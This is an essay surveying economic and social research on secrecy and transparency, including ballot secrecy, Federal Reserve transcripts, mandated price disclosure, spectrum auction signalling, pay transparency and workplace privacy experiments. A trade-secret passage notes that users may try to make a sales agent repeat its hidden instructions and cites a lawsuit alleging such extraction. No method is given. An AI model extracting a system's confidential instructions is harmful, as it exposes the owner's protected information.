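*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2013) reports an experiment on whether reassuring people that their ballots are secret makes them more likely to vote. Before the 2010 election, researchers sent randomly chosen registered voters a letter explaining how the law protects ballot secrecy. Turnout rose by more than three percentage points, or about a fifth, among people with no record of having voted. The letter had no apparent effect on people who had voted before. The experiment did not measure whom people voted for.

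### New ways to show a vote

When people vote by post, a relative, an employer or a campaigner can ask to see the ballot before the voter seals the envelope, and no official is there to stop them. About three in ten American voters voted by mail in 2024. In 2018, people working for a political operative in North Carolina illegally collected absentee ballots, and the state elections board ordered a new congressional election. That case mainly concerned tampering, but anyone who collects an unsealed ballot can also read it. Britain's Elections Act 2022 extended the secrecy rules to postal votes and barred campaigners from handling other people's postal votes, with exceptions such as for the votes of close relatives.

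A voter with a phone can also photograph her marked ballot and leave with something close to proof of how she voted, which the booth is meant to prevent. Italy banned phones from polling booths in 2008 for this reason. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban on sharing such pictures in *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016), partly because the state could not point to recent vote buying that involved them. A photograph is imperfect proof, since a voter can take it, say she has spoiled the ballot and ask for another. A buyer could demand a video that follows the ballot into the box, though that would be harder to film unnoticed.

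Secrecy can also fail through poor design. In Georgia's October 2024 parliamentary election, voters fed their ballots into counting machines. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported frequent breaches of secrecy, and Georgian lawyers complained in court that the ink showed through the back of the ballot. Even if nobody exploited this, voters under pressure from an employer or a party had reason to fear that their votes would be seen.

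### A committee learns that it has an audience

The committee that sets American interest rates lost its privacy almost by accident. Staff of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that no other record survived once the staff reused the tapes. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

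*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses the transcripts to test whether he was right. Economic theory suggests that an audience has two effects. A member who expects outsiders to judge her expertise has more reason to study the data before a meeting, which economists call discipline. She may also avoid disagreeing with her colleagues, because a mistake makes her look less competent if she made it alone than if everyone made it. Members who are unsure of their own ability should conform most, while those who are sure of it may instead exaggerate their differences to look clever.

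The committee's meetings have two main discussions. In one, members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the other, the chairman proposes a policy and the members respond. After October 1993, the meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches. In the policy discussion, members spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited many more numbers in both discussions.

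Some of this might have happened anyway, because the economy and the subjects under discussion also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have less of a reputation, so they have more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions. The table shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

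| Newer member compared with a veteran | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |

Newer members also raised a wider range of subjects when discussing the economy, which suggests they had prepared more. When discussing policy, they kept to a narrower range and, judging by their language, became about three percentage points less likely than veterans to disagree with Greenspan. Almost none of these differences appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented reform date of October 1990.

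So Greenspan was right that publicity would inhibit discussion, but it also made members better prepared. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the subjects a member raised predicted what others discussed later in the same meeting or in the next one. By this measure, newer members became more influential with both the committee and Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain in information outweighed the loss from conformity. That is reasonable, but a member can change what others discuss without improving the decision, and they did not test whether the committee set interest rates better.

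Votes are another sign of conformity. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank*, a Cato Institute article, reports that committee members from the central bank's governing board in Washington cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013. In the last twenty of those years, they cast only 4 of the 76 dissents, and the presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the rest. The transcripts can't fully explain the drop, because the presidents faced the same publicity and continued to dissent.

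The transcripts exposed only what members said aloud. A member who doubted Greenspan's proposal could protect herself by keeping quiet, and judging by the figures, some seem to have done so. An audience that could inspect her reasoning would have seen the doubt anyway. She might then have had no reason to hide it from her colleagues, or she might have avoided forming opinions that could embarrass her. We cannot tell which from the Federal Reserve's experience, because members could always stay silent.

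### Publicity without voters

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran randomly chose 144 of the 463 delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly to receive more publicity. They worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to create web pages with transcripts of these delegates' speeches and questions and scorecards of their activity, and updated the pages throughout one session.

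Vietnam has a single ruling party, and delegates may question its ministers directly. The leadership can learn from these questions where policy is causing discontent, but it doesn't want the public to see serious division. Malesky and colleagues therefore expected delegates with their own pages to criticize more cautiously.

On average, the pages made no detectable difference to how delegates behaved. But where more people had internet subscriptions, delegates with pages asked fewer questions. Where about 8% of people had subscriptions, as in the two largest cities, they also reduced their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12% compared with delegates who had no page. Delegates with pages were 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Party officials renominated them less often or put them in districts that were harder to win. Voters did not seem to be responsible for the lower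 re-election rate.

The experiment assigned pages to delegates at random, but it could not randomize internet access in their provinces. Large cities differ from the countryside in many other ways, so the finding about caution is less secure than the design first suggests, and Malesky and colleagues call their later results more speculative. The assembly's sessions were also already public before the experiment began. Anderson, who disputes the study's negative verdict in a World Bank comment, *Sunshine works*, describes the pages as an additional spotlight. The experiment therefore measured the effect of more publicity for some delegates, and cannot show what would happen if a closed assembly began meeting in public.

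### Why legislators still vote in public

Publicity can make representatives timid, yet most democracies record how representatives vote on laws so that citizens can judge them. Malesky and colleagues describe two ways this should help. Legislators who expect voters to notice their conduct have a reason to improve it, and voters can replace legislators who don't improve.

There is some evidence that transparency makes politicians work harder and helps voters punish misconduct. In a pilot study in Uganda that Malesky and colleagues cite, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein produced scorecards for randomly chosen members of parliament, who became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. In other experiments, voters who learned about corruption or criminal records punished the politicians responsible. Uganda's members of parliament faced competitive elections, though the country is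 far from a full democracy, whereas party officials in Vietnam largely decided whether a delegate could keep their seat.

When a legislator's vote is published, however, anyone can see it. Constituents can use the record to hold him to his promises, but party leaders and donors can also use it to check that he did as they asked. The case for recorded votes therefore depends on constituents being able to reward and punish him at least as effectively as anyone else can.

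Many governments try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing decisions but keeping the discussions behind them private. Malesky and colleagues note that in most countries citizens can't request the working papers behind a decision until after the government has carried it out. This lets advisers argue for unpopular options while the choice is still open. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in releasing meeting transcripts is a similar compromise, although it did not stop newer members from becoming more cautious.

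## The historical record: published prices, pay and inventions

Governments have often made firms publish prices that only their customers used to know. Officials usually hope that buyers will shop around, but rival sellers can read the same prices. Buyers gained in some markets and sellers in others, and comparing these markets gives a fairly good idea of why.

### Concrete in Denmark

Danish builders used to buy ready-mixed concrete at confidential discounts. Each producer posted a list price, but the average customer paid at least a quarter less, and rival producers did not know exactly how much less. The Danish Competition Council thought this secrecy weakened competition. In October 1993 it decided to collect the invoice prices of two grades of concrete at 18 plants and publish each firm's figures roughly every three months.

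Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that the average price in the sample rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%. The increase was sharpest around Aarhus, where the two largest producers had plants about two kilometres apart. The Council published January's prices in April and April's in early July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20% to 25%. Those prices had at first varied by up to 30% around their average, but by 1995 they varied by only 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

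A secret discount can win a customer before rivals know about it. Once rivals can see the invoices, they will match the discount, so it wins few customers and lowers the price for everyone. The producers did not have to discuss this with one another. They would also have struggled to collect the figures themselves, because a firm that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie about them to its trade association. The cartels in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model could benefit from privacy because each firm had its own territory, but the producers around Aarhus competed for the same building sites.

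The construction industry's recovery in 1994 might also have raised prices, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher, the plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues could not measure the effect of publication precisely because they had no prices from before 1994 and no regions without publication for comparison. Prices rose much less in northern Jutland, where plants had few close competitors to watch, and in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996.

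### Petrol stations in Chile

In March 2012, Chile's government opened a website on which petrol stations had to post any price change within 15 minutes. The website covered Santiago first and the whole country by July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure*, compared cities the website already covered with cities it did not yet cover. Stations' margins rose by about 9% on average. They rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest.

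Luco explains the difference with a model in which the website has two opposite effects. To illustrate them, suppose two stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $1,600 a day until the other matches it, and then both earn $800 a day. The table compares thirty days of earnings with and without the price cut.

| | Gained before the rival matches | Lost afterwards | Net result |
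|---|---|---|---|
| Rival matches after 10 days | $6,000 | $4,000 | +$2,000 |
| Rival matches after 4 days | $2,400 | $5,200 | −$2,800 |
| Rival matches after 4 days, but more drivers compare prices and the cutter earns $2,500 a day | $6,000 | $5,200 | +$800 |

The website made price cuts less attractive to stations by helping their rivals notice them sooner, but more attractive by helping drivers find the cheaper station. To see which effect was stronger in each neighbourhood, Luco used records of where people were when they looked up prices on a smartphone app. Margins were lower where more people searched. People in richer areas searched more, and once he accounted for that, income no longer had a clear effect on margins.

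This explanation is less well supported than the 9% average. The app's records do not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on their rivals, and people may search more because local prices are rising. Luco also cites two studies of a similar scheme in South Korea that disagree about whether margins rose or fell as more people got smartphones.

### Supermarkets, bonds and a motorway

Since May 2015, Israeli supermarket chains have had to put the price of every item in every shop online. The law passed more than a year before it took effect, which gave Ater and Rigbi time to measure prices beforehand for *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (2023). They compared changes in supermarket prices with changes in four other groups of prices, including the chains' own online prices, which had always been visible, and prices in small groceries, which were exempt. In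 their 2019 draft, they report that supermarket prices fell 4% to 5% relative to these groups, mainly at the more expensive chains and in shops with weak local competition.

Few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data to compare hundreds of items across chains, and the discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. Shoppers could thus learn which chains were cheap without looking anything up. The chains also sold thousands of products, which probably made it harder for them to coordinate prices than for sellers of a single grade of petrol or concrete.

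American investors used to buy corporate bonds by telephoning dealers, without knowing what others had just paid. In July 2002 the securities industry's regulator began publishing completed trades through a system called TRACE. Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman estimated in 2006 that insurance companies' trading costs fell by about half for bonds TRACE covered and by about a fifth for bonds it did not. The smaller drop may have occurred because investors could use the published prices to judge similar bonds, or because something else was reducing trading costs. In 2013 Paul Asquith, Thomas Covert and Parag Pathak found that publication brought the prices of different trades closer together but reduced trading in some bonds, especially those with low credit ratings. Dealers may be less willing to hold a risky bond if everyone can see what they paid for it.

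*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* examines an Italian motorway where drivers knew nothing about prices at the stations ahead until new signs showed them the prices at the next four. According to Luco, margins fell by 20%. The owners could already learn one another's prices by driving along the road, so the signs mostly informed customers. In Denmark, the producers learned more than the builders did, because they could see which rivals had undercut them. A builder who read that someone else had received a large discount three months earlier could not insist on the same one.

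The number of sellers matters too, because a firm with one or two rivals can easily work out who is taking its customers and respond. A Danish builder typically had fewer than five plants within reach, while an investor could call many bond dealers. But having few sellers did not always lead to higher prices. Five chains had made 63% of Israel's supermarket sales in 2011, and their prices still fell.

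AI agents that shopped for people could compare every price, which would make price cuts more rewarding, as in the last row of the table. But sellers' agents could match a cut within seconds, and the first seller would then gain almost nothing, however many customers saw the cut. Showing prices only to customers would not prevent this, since a rival's agent could pose as a customer.

### Bids that carried a warning

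In the American spectrum auctions of the 1990s, bidders used published bids to threaten one another. The Federal Communications Commission sold regional mobile telephone licences simultaneously, in rounds that continued until nobody raised any bid. After each round, it published every bid and the bidder's name.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between two companies, USWest and McLeod, in the auction of 1996–97. They kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC listed as market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid for 35 rounds. The last three digits indicated that the bid was a response to the contest over Rochester. McLeod paid $58,000 more than its earlier bid to recover Waterloo, and then bid for Rochester again. USWest responded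 with a bid of $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets and raised its own bid for Rochester. McLeod gave up, and USWest won the Rochester licence.

Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of coded or retaliatory bidding among 23,157 bids, and 19 of them succeeded. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In two of the three groups of licences, they paid an average of $2.50 per resident, compared with $4.34 for the other bidders.

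The licences that bidders won directly through these signals were not noticeably cheaper than others. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders probably signalled where competition was strongest, and that a known threat can lower prices even where nobody has to carry it out. The six also paid less after adjustment for differences between markets. But that may be because they were skilled bidders, and Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence of signalling is circumstantial.

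The FCC later made bidders choose from a menu of fixed amounts, so they could no longer put codes in their bids. But they could still retaliate. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how in 2006 a small company, Cavalier, bid for a licence in Hawaii on which T-Mobile had long been the highest bidder. T-Mobile immediately bid for a Missouri licence on which Cavalier had been leading. It was T-Mobile's only bid for that licence in the auction. Cavalier then bid for the Missouri licence again and never made another bid for the Hawaii one.

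The FCC also hid bidders' names until the end of its 2008 auction. Suspected retaliation fell from 136 episodes in 2006 to 78 in 2008 by one of Bajari and Yeo's definitions, and from 38 to 17 by their strictest, although bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008. The licences, companies and minimum bids also differed between the auctions, so the comparison does not prove that hiding names reduced collusion.

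MetroPCS and some other bidders opposed the change, arguing that anonymity would hurt small firms because their lenders wanted to see that larger companies were bidding for the same licences. Other firms' bids can be useful evidence of what a licence is worth. The FCC's 2008 rules preserved part of that information by letting bidders see the highest price on each licence.

### What colleagues earn

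When pay is transparent, a worker who learns that a colleague earns more can ask for the same. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) argue in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* that employers will anticipate this and bargain harder from the start.

Suppose a firm pays ten people £100 a day each. One of them is worth £130 a day to the firm and asks for £115. If her pay is private, the firm can agree and still gain £15 a day from employing her. If the other nine would find out and could insist on the same rise, agreeing would cost the firm an extra £150 a day, and it would rather let her leave. She can see that the firm would really refuse, so she settles for less. As the model predicts, transparency would change little if workers had little power to bargain individually in the first place.

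Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested the model on American state laws that protect employees' right to discuss their pay with colleagues. Average wages, adjusted for inflation, fell by about 2%. An earlier paper, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), found that transparency made pay more equal but lower in online markets for temporary work. Transparency also increased hiring, and employers' profits rose by 27% in the paper's field experiment.

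Pay gaps between men and women narrowed in Denmark and Canada after pay was disclosed. Denmark began requiring larger firms to report men's and women's pay separately in 2006. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found that the gap at these firms shrank by about two percentage points, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. In Canada, Michael Baker and colleagues found that publishing university salaries closed between 20% and 40% of the gap between male and female academics. Whether transparency was an improvement depends partly on how much one values equal pay compared with high average pay. Workers who could have negotiated well in private lose the most.

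The European Union adopted a pay transparency directive in 2023 and gave its members three years to put it into national law. UNSW BusinessThink's *How pay transparency laws have reduced salaries by 2 per cent* warns that such laws could reduce wages, as they did in the United States. The American estimate may not apply in Europe, because the directive also requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or its range. Applicants can use this to choose between employers, which gives employers a reason to offer more. It is too early to judge the directive by its results.

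### Secrets that the law protects

Under American federal law, a firm can sue over a stolen trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because others do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's 2016 directive sets a similar test.

Reasonable measures to protect a secret do not have to block every possible view of it. In 1970 an American appeals court heard a case against two photographers whom an unknown client had hired to take pictures from the air of a chemical plant that DuPont was building. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures might have revealed a secret process. The court held that DuPont did not have to put up an expensive temporary cover, and that taking the pictures could be improper even though the photographers had broken no other law.

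A company that puts its pricing formula in a sales agent's instructions has a similar problem, except that every customer can talk to the agent and try to make it repeat those instructions. If this is widely known to work, a court might decide that the company had not taken reasonable measures. The company would be in a stronger position if it kept the formula on a separate server that gave the agent only the final price, tested the agent for leaks, and required users to agree not to extract its instructions. In February 2025 the medical software company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tricked OpenEvidence's system into revealing its instructions.

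How a competitor obtained an agent would probably matter too. Stealing a copy from a company's server is plainly improper. Buying the agent and asking it thousands of test questions looks more like taking apart a product, which the law generally allows unless a contract forbids it. If so, trade-secret law would offer little protection against simulation by a competitor who obtained its copy honestly.

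### Secrecy and patents

Many firms depend on secrecy more than on patents. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, managers said secrecy had effectively protected about half of their new products, and patents about a third. They said patents had effectively protected less than a quarter of their new manufacturing processes, which competitors rarely get to see. These figures are managers' opinions, and software firms today may answer differently.

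Stronger protection for secrets seems to encourage some research. American states adopted a uniform trade-secret law at different times, and the economist Ivan Png used those dates to compare companies in work published in 2017. He found that the law was associated with more research spending among larger companies and in high-technology industries. Companies also took out fewer patents after the law was adopted, which suggests that they kept secret some inventions they would otherwise have published. This protection benefits the inventing company but prevents other inventors from learning from what it keeps secret.

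A change in American patent law shows how earlier disclosure can help others. Patent applications in the United States used to stay secret until the patent office granted them, often years later. Under a 1999 law, the office began publishing most new applications 18 months after filing. The change did not affect European patents, so in 2023 Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared them with American patents on the same inventions. Later inventors began to cite the American patents sooner and more often. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests less duplicated work. Companies increased their research spending more in fields where applications had stayed secret longer, by about 4% for a one-standard-deviation difference in delay.

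Inventors still had some protection after publication. If the patent was granted, its owner could claim royalties from someone who had knowingly used the published invention in the meantime. This comes close to solving Arrow's problem of selling an idea without giving it away. But the study covers only inventions that their owners had chosen to patent. Owners could still keep a furnace setting or a training method secret, and these may be the ideas for which early disclosure would have done the most harm. If agents could read one another's ideas, inventors would lose that choice and would not automatically gain any right to payment.

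### From visible prices to visible plans

A published price is one a firm has already decided to charge. The Danish figures were months old by the time rivals saw them, and even Chile's website showed a price cut only after drivers could get the lower price. A rival that could read a station's plans might respond before any customer benefited from the cut.

The nearest case to a published plan comes from Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to tell the authorities each day what they would charge the next. Luco cites research by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, who found that the stations took twelve years to learn how to coordinate prices effectively through this system. Programs might learn much faster. But a firm considering a price cut most needs to know how its rivals would respond, and a station's price for tomorrow does not show what it will do if a rival undercuts it the day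 after. USWest had to spend money on bids in Iowa to convey that kind of plan. If McLeod could have read USWest's plans, it would have known at no cost whether the threat was real, and might have ignored it if it was a bluff.

Competition can also weaken when a firm loses information about its rivals. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that all received detailed data on one another's prices until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Competition then weakened. A firm that cannot see its rivals' small price changes cannot react to them, so it is in effect committed to its own price, and the others can safely charge more.

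In all of these markets, buyers saw only what sellers charged. No law let a Danish builder see the lowest price a producer would have accepted, or let a job applicant see the most an employer would have paid. Producers and employers would probably have lost if these limits had been visible, much as Ana and Ben each did when the other could see their limit, but there is no historical measurement of how much.

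## Experiments that made people more visible to one another

The historical record contains little about privacy norms. No law introduced the custom of turning a colleague's payslip face down, so nobody can compare the years before and after it. The evidence on such customs comes mostly from theories about what they do and from experiments in which researchers controlled who could see what. Experiments can also fill a gap in the history of bargaining, because a researcher can tell one person what another stands to gain.

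### What reticence might be for

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended reticence in his essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998). In one example, a writer meets a critic at a party after the critic has published a hostile review of the writer's latest book. Both know about the review, but they talk a little stiffly about real estate. Nagel doesn't think they are deceiving each other. Leaving the review unmentioned lets them share a room without having to settle a quarrel that neither could win. He thinks people feel so much envy, contempt, boredom and desire that ordinary dealings would be very difficult if each feeling needed a response. He also argues that some parts of life, such as sex and grief, require freedom from the thought that others are watching.

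These two arguments imply different effects of inspection. The writer and the critic already know the awkward fact, so two agents that could read each other's contempt might still talk politely about real estate. Their politeness would fail only if they felt obliged to respond to what they had read. But if some parts of life need freedom from observers, any inspection would damage them, even by a tactful observer.

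The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that no system of norms could survive complete knowledge of how people behave. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 employees take stationery home and the firm catches three. Those three look like exceptions, so everyone else can go on believing that most people obey the rule. If the firm caught all 60, it could hardly dismiss them, a reprimand would carry little shame, and the honest 40 would learn that they were in the minority.

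Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal fossilised wood, and left marked pieces along the paths. About 8% of the marked pieces disappeared near signs saying that many past visitors had taken wood, compared with under 2% near signs asking visitors not to take any. Learning that others are breaking a rule can apparently encourage people to break it, at least when the offence is small and the offenders are strangers.

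The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Nagel, points out that many of the conflicts privacy prevents come from other social norms. A woman who wants to stay with an unfaithful husband may have to hide what she knows only because her friends would expect her to leave him. Hanson suspects that people support strict norms partly because they can sound virtuous while expecting to evade them. If he is right, making conduct visible might lead people to relax the rules they never meant to keep and leave the others in place, whereas Popitz expected norms in general to collapse. The experiment with signs in the park can't show who is right, because it tested a single rule that most visitors obeyed anyway.

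Timur Kuran, another economist, argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that concealment helps bad arrangements last. People who dislike a government pretend to support it, which leads others to think dissent is rare. Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest whatever the others do. Two would join if they saw two protesters, and six more would join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively. The tenth would never join. So one person protests and nine stay at home. If one of the two becomes just bold enough to join a single protester, there are now two protesters, so a third joins, then a fourth, until nine people are protesting, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

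A 2020 experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott supports his account on a smaller scale. The researchers surveyed married men in Riyadh, most of whom privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home but underestimated how many of the others agreed. They then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, the wives of the men who had been told were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

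The men learned only a total, as voters do after a secret ballot, not what any particular man thought. The experiment therefore supports Kuran but doesn't show that people would gain if their individual opinions became visible. In Kuran's example, the nine reluctant protesters would be safer if they could read one another's opinions, but in more danger if the police could read them too.

### Curtains in a phone factory

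The best-known field experiment on privacy at work took place in southern China, at what was then the world's second largest mobile phone factory. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes open floors the length of several football fields, where hat colours showed each worker's job and rank. Managers believed that seeing everything helped them spread good methods and correct bad ones.

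Three Chinese-born students first worked on the production lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues taught them the official way to do each task, to be used when anyone was watching, and often a faster way for the rest of the time. Officially, for example, workers had to attach bar-coded covers to circuit boards one at a time and then take every board off its rack again to scan it. Workers preferred to scan the codes while they were still on the roll, and one student estimated that their method of applying them was at least four times as fast. Lookouts warned of approaching managers, whose coloured hats were visible from far away. Bernstein found that output fell when supervisors were near and the suggestion boxes stayed empty.

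The workers said they hid their methods because explaining them was too much trouble. If something went wrong and a manager saw them departing from the posted instructions, he would blame the departure, even if it was how they were fixing the problem. They also lacked the data to prove that a new method was better.

Bernstein had planned an experiment that would increase transparency. While preparing for it, engineers hung a curtain between two lines, and a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive if curtains closed it off completely. Bernstein tested her idea instead. He enclosed two randomly chosen lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, for five months and compared these four crews with 28 others making nearly the same products.

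| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four crews behind curtains | 216 | 240 |
| 28 other crews | 219 | 218 |

The enclosed crews gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or nearly 12%. Adjusting for lasting differences between lines reduces the estimated gain to around 15 units, or 7%. Output rose even more on the night shift, which thought the curtains were for the day shift. This is evidence against the gain coming from workers knowing they were being studied, though it is somewhat weakened by the crews swapping shifts every month or so. Still, it would be odd for a novelty effect to last five months. A bigger worry is that only two lines had curtains, so anything peculiar to either could have affected the result.

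In interviews, the workers gave three reasons for the improvement, which they considered about equally important. They could deal with small problems immediately, for instance by moving people to where work was piling up. They could try out ideas before having to defend them. And they no longer wasted time hiding things or dealing with visitors who picked up parts and chatted. On one line, the supervisor's assistant had workers copy down the English error messages they couldn't read, persuaded an engineer to translate them, and posted the translations beside the computers.

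The curtains made the workers more visible to one another. The workers moved the whiteboard, whose hourly figures were suspiciously smooth, to the outside of the curtain and put the true figures on screens inside. The curtains hid the workers' methods, but managers could still follow each line's output and defects electronically. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and people went behind the curtains to find out what had changed.

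The experiment is weaker evidence against transparency in general than its output figures suggest, because the workers were hiding from a particular kind of manager. If managers had welcomed better methods, openness could have spread the faster way of handling bar codes to all the lines. Managers who could read the workers' thoughts would certainly have discovered it, but we can't learn from the experiment whether they would have adopted or forbidden it, because the workers could always put on a performance for anyone who came to look.

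### A country's incomes online

Norwegians have long been able to find out what their neighbours earn, but they usually had to visit a tax office or consult a printed list. In the autumn of 2001, newspapers put the tax records online, where anyone could search them by name. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the consequences in a 2020 paper. He used the change as a natural experiment, one that the researcher does not control, and compared people it affected more with people it affected less.

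The study used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change had a larger effect on people with better internet access. The difference in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29%, and the difference in life satisfaction by 21%. A plausible reason is that people learned how their incomes compared with other people's, and that others now knew it too. These figures measure only the gap between rich and poor, not whether Norwegians became happier or less happy on average. People with good internet access may also have differed from others in ways the surveys did not record.

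The online records probably made some poorer people feel worse, but they also helped the tax authority. Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen estimated in 2015 that, after the records went online, business owners reported about 3% more income in places where the records had previously been hard to consult, presumably because they feared neighbours would notice an implausibly low figure.

In 2014 the government began letting people see who had looked up their records. Searches fell sharply, though the records remained just as public. Evidently, many people had wanted to look only if they could do so anonymously. A system that showed people everyone who inspected their files might therefore reduce snooping while keeping the files open.

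### Knowing what the other side stands to gain

In the late 1970s, the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues began a series of experiments on how people bargain when they know each other's stakes. Two players had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The players had different prizes, so one might stand to win $5 and the other $20. If they couldn't agree before time ran out, neither won anything.

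| Division of tickets | $5 player expects | $20 player expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | $2.50 | $10 | $12.50 |
| 80 to the $5 player, 20 to the other | $4 | $4 | $8 |

In the first experiment, which Roth and Michael Malouf published in 1979, one player's prize was three times the other's in some games. Players who knew only their own prize usually divided the tickets about equally. When both players knew the two prizes, the one with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which brought their expected winnings closer together. A leading theory of bargaining at the time implied that this information would make no difference, because knowing the other player's prize does not change the value of a player's own tickets.

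Roth and Keith Murnighan then varied who knew what, in an experiment published in 1982 that used prizes of $5 and $20. The $5 player's knowledge mattered most. If that player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around equal and 80–20 divisions of the tickets. Otherwise, most pairs divided the tickets equally, even if the $20 player knew both prizes, since that player benefited from the other's ignorance and had little reason to correct it.

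Pairs failed to agree most often, about a third of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player didn't know this. A demand for 80 tickets probably looked like greed to a $20 player who couldn't see the reason for it. Pairs failed less often when each player knew what the other knew, so making the inspection visible can help, as it did in Norway.

The models of Ana and Ben assume that each trader wants only the best price. Roth's players also argued about fairness, and seeing the stakes gave the player with the smaller prize a better argument. Their agreements were more equal but lowered the total they could expect to win. They could have avoided this by giving most of the tickets to the $20 player and sharing the winnings, but the experiment did not allow that. A buyer and seller of a car can divide the gains equally by adjusting the price, without reducing the total.

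People can also hide a mean offer when the other side doesn't know how much there is to divide. Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel (1993) had one player divide a sum of between 1 and 6 units, which only that player knew. The other player saw the offer and could accept it or leave both with nothing. An offer of 2 might be half of 4 or a third of 6, and the receiver could not tell which. Players with a large sum often offered an amount that would have been fair if the sum had been smaller. If receivers had seen the sum, they could have held out for more. But some would presumably have refused 2 out of 6, an offer they would have accepted without knowing the sum, and both players would have earned nothing.

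Some people also prefer not to know how their choices affect others. In a 2007 study, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang offered participants a choice between $5 each for themselves and a stranger, and $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger. About a quarter chose the $6. In another version, participants could see their own payments but had to click a button to find out whether the $6 option was worse for the stranger. Clicking was free, yet 44% didn't do it, and when the $6 option was worse for the stranger, most participants chose it. People who are able to inspect something therefore won't always do so, particularly if what they find might oblige them to behave better. Whether a software agent looked would depend on its owner's instructions.

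### Silence in the laboratory

In theory, people who can prove good news will do so until others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this process, called unravelling, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If everyone reasons fully, only senders with a 1 are willing to stay silent, and receivers guess 1 whenever a sender says nothing.

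Senders with high numbers nearly always revealed them, but those with low numbers often kept quiet, and they benefited because receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent. Suppose a receiver guesses 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. A sender with a 3 will reveal it, but a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. Only 1s and 2s are then silent, and if they are equally common, the correct guess is 1.5, so the receiver's guess is one point too high. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour fairly accurately, so most of the failure came from the receivers.

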